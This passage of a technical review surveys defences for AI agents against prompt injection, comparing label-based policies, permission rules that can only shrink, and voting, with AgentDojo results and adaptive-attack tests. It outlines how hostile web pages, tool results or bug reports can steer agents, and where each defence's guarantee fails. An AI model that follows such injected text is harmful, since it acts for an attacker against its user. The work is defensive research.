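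The policies reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 against the ordinary agent without policies to zero, by Costa and colleagues' own count. AgentDojo's automatic check recorded three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues excluded cases in which the policy had blocked or permitted the action or the attack had changed only text. They therefore don't count a falsified summary as a successful attack, though it may still matter to the user.

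*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the spread of labels in another way. Before each step, a screening model estimates which parts of the conversation the agent needs. The software combines the labels of those parts and hides everything whose label is more restrictive than the combined one. If the policy doesn't allow the proposed call under the combined label, the software asks the user to confirm it. A mistake by the screening model may hide something useful or cause an unnecessary confirmation request, but it can't let hidden text influence the agent. On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policies and lowered task completion under attack by about 2%.

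### Permission rules that can only shrink

*Progent: Securing AI Agents with Privilege Control* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks the names and arguments of tool calls without tracking where the data came from. A rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice, and by default Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

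Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that the rules $P$ allow. For each proposed replacement $P'$, a solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly, checks whether

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

If so, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if hostile text misleads the model that proposes the changes.

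This doesn't prove that the permissions are right. Suppose the rules allow Slack messages to anyone, and a hostile tool result leads the model to restrict them to the attacker. The solver accepts the change because it removes permissions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also points out that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete policies and doesn't cover attacks on the agent's text.

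With GPT-4o, Progent reduced AgentDojo's attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The software approved every expansion in that test, so the theorem placed no limit on how far permissions could grow. The rate was 2.5% with only the initial rules, and zero when a person reviewed the rules and every expansion. Only 6% of updates needed approval, which suggests that review is practical for tasks like these.

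### Different premises from voting

These systems work only if their labels and rules are right. Narisetty and colleagues note that the software trusts hostile text if a user pastes it into a request. Zhong and colleagues leave labeling to developers and call it an open problem. The software also has to propagate labels correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL's interpreter can miss a dependence on untrusted data when that data determines whether the program assigns a value.

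These premises all concern the defender's own system, which the defender can inspect and repair without predicting the attacker's wording. Voting and masking instead need a corruption budget and enough redundancy for the right answer to survive. The table compares the two approaches, assuming the software enforces its policies correctly.

| Situation | Voting or masking | Labels and policies |
|---|---|---|
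| One of ten pages is hostile | Can guarantee the right answer | The answer may be false, but no forbidden call follows |
| All ten pages are hostile | No guarantee | The answer may be false, but no forbidden call follows |
| The only page with the answer is hostile | No guarantee | The answer may be false, but no forbidden call follows |
| The software labels a hostile page as trusted | Unaffected, if within the budget | The guarantee may fail |

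### Voting on values and labelling actions

The two approaches can be combined, because labels protect the choice of action and voting can protect the values that action uses. Suppose the agent that owes Joe for the bouquet finds ten web pages. An isolated model reads each page separately and returns a price. Eight pages give \$40, one gives \$400 and one gives no price.

The lead of seven votes withstands changes to any three pages. A policy could allow the payment if the recipient's name came from the user and the vote on the amount had a lead of more than $2k'$, where $k'$ is the number of hostile pages the defender wants to withstand. The money would then go to Joe whatever the pages contained. If at most three pages were hostile, the amount would also be the same as without the attack.

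If the price appears on only one page, it leads by one vote. That lead is too small even for $k' = 1$, so the agent has to ask the user. Labels that record where information originated would also let the software count copies of the same source only once.

Such a rule would fit easily into FIDES, because its labels already record each value's type and a policy can treat a yes-or-no answer more leniently than free text. The label could also record how many hostile sources a value can withstand. If one value withstands three hostile pages and another withstands one, anything computed from both is guaranteed against only one hostile page.

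CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and RTBAS don't include such a vote. SMSR, which defends an agent's saved notes, partly combines the two ideas. It accepts only signed notes and then votes over random selections of them, but it protects the agent's answer and has no policy for tool calls.

### When the plan has to change

Xiang and colleagues object to fixed plans mainly because real tasks change as the agent works. In one of their examples, an agent has to fetch sales figures from a billing service that has moved to a new address, but a fixed program keeps calling the old one. The plan could include a branch for that error, but a debugging agent can't foresee every error, because each repair may reveal another.

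Fixed permissions cause the same difficulty. If a developer asks an agent to find out why a service crashes, the evidence may be in a log file that nobody thought to include in the policy.

Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a new plan or policy, so the benchmark hardly tests this. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks in which the agent has to act on what it finds, and none combined strong security, usefulness and speed. They also criticise earlier benchmarks, on which many defences had scored well by suppressing information that realistic tasks need.

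Xiang and colleagues also argue that some security decisions need a model's judgement. A fixed rule can't determine whether the billing service's new address serves the user's request or sends the agent to a risky source. Hostile text could mislead the model, so they propose showing it only the proposed change and a structured record of the agent's steps, never the original web page, and asking only whether the change fits the task. They accept that this gives up a complete formal guarantee and aim to make attacks harder.

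This restriction helps, but the proposed change may still contain something the attacker chose. In another of their examples, a bug report recommends running a command that looks necessary to reproduce the fault but executes malicious code. A short, structured proposal to run that command could look as reasonable as the report. Trusting the model to reject the proposal is an attack-side assumption, although it covers far fewer inputs than trusting the agent with the whole report.

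Xiang and colleagues prefer fixed checks where possible. A model could write a rule that takes a company's revenue from one cell of a table and rejects anything that isn't a number. The number may still be false, as with any typed value. For ambiguous requests, such as summarising "urgent" emails, they recommend asking the user.

They also criticise Progent for letting unrestricted tool results influence its policy updates. The solver and approval step in Progent's current version partly address this, but whoever approves an expansion of the policy still has to judge whether the task needs it.

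### An adaptive test of Progent

Most published results for these systems come from fixed lists of attacks, but in June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent against an adaptive attack, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The standard attack succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded in 2.6% of cases with Progent. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

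The result is more encouraging than those of Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks broke most of the twelve defences they tested. But it covers one defence, one weak model and one kind of attack, and in one of the three settings no attack succeeded even without a defence. Narisetty and colleagues leave open whether a stronger attack would succeed, including one that uses only actions the agent is already allowed to take.
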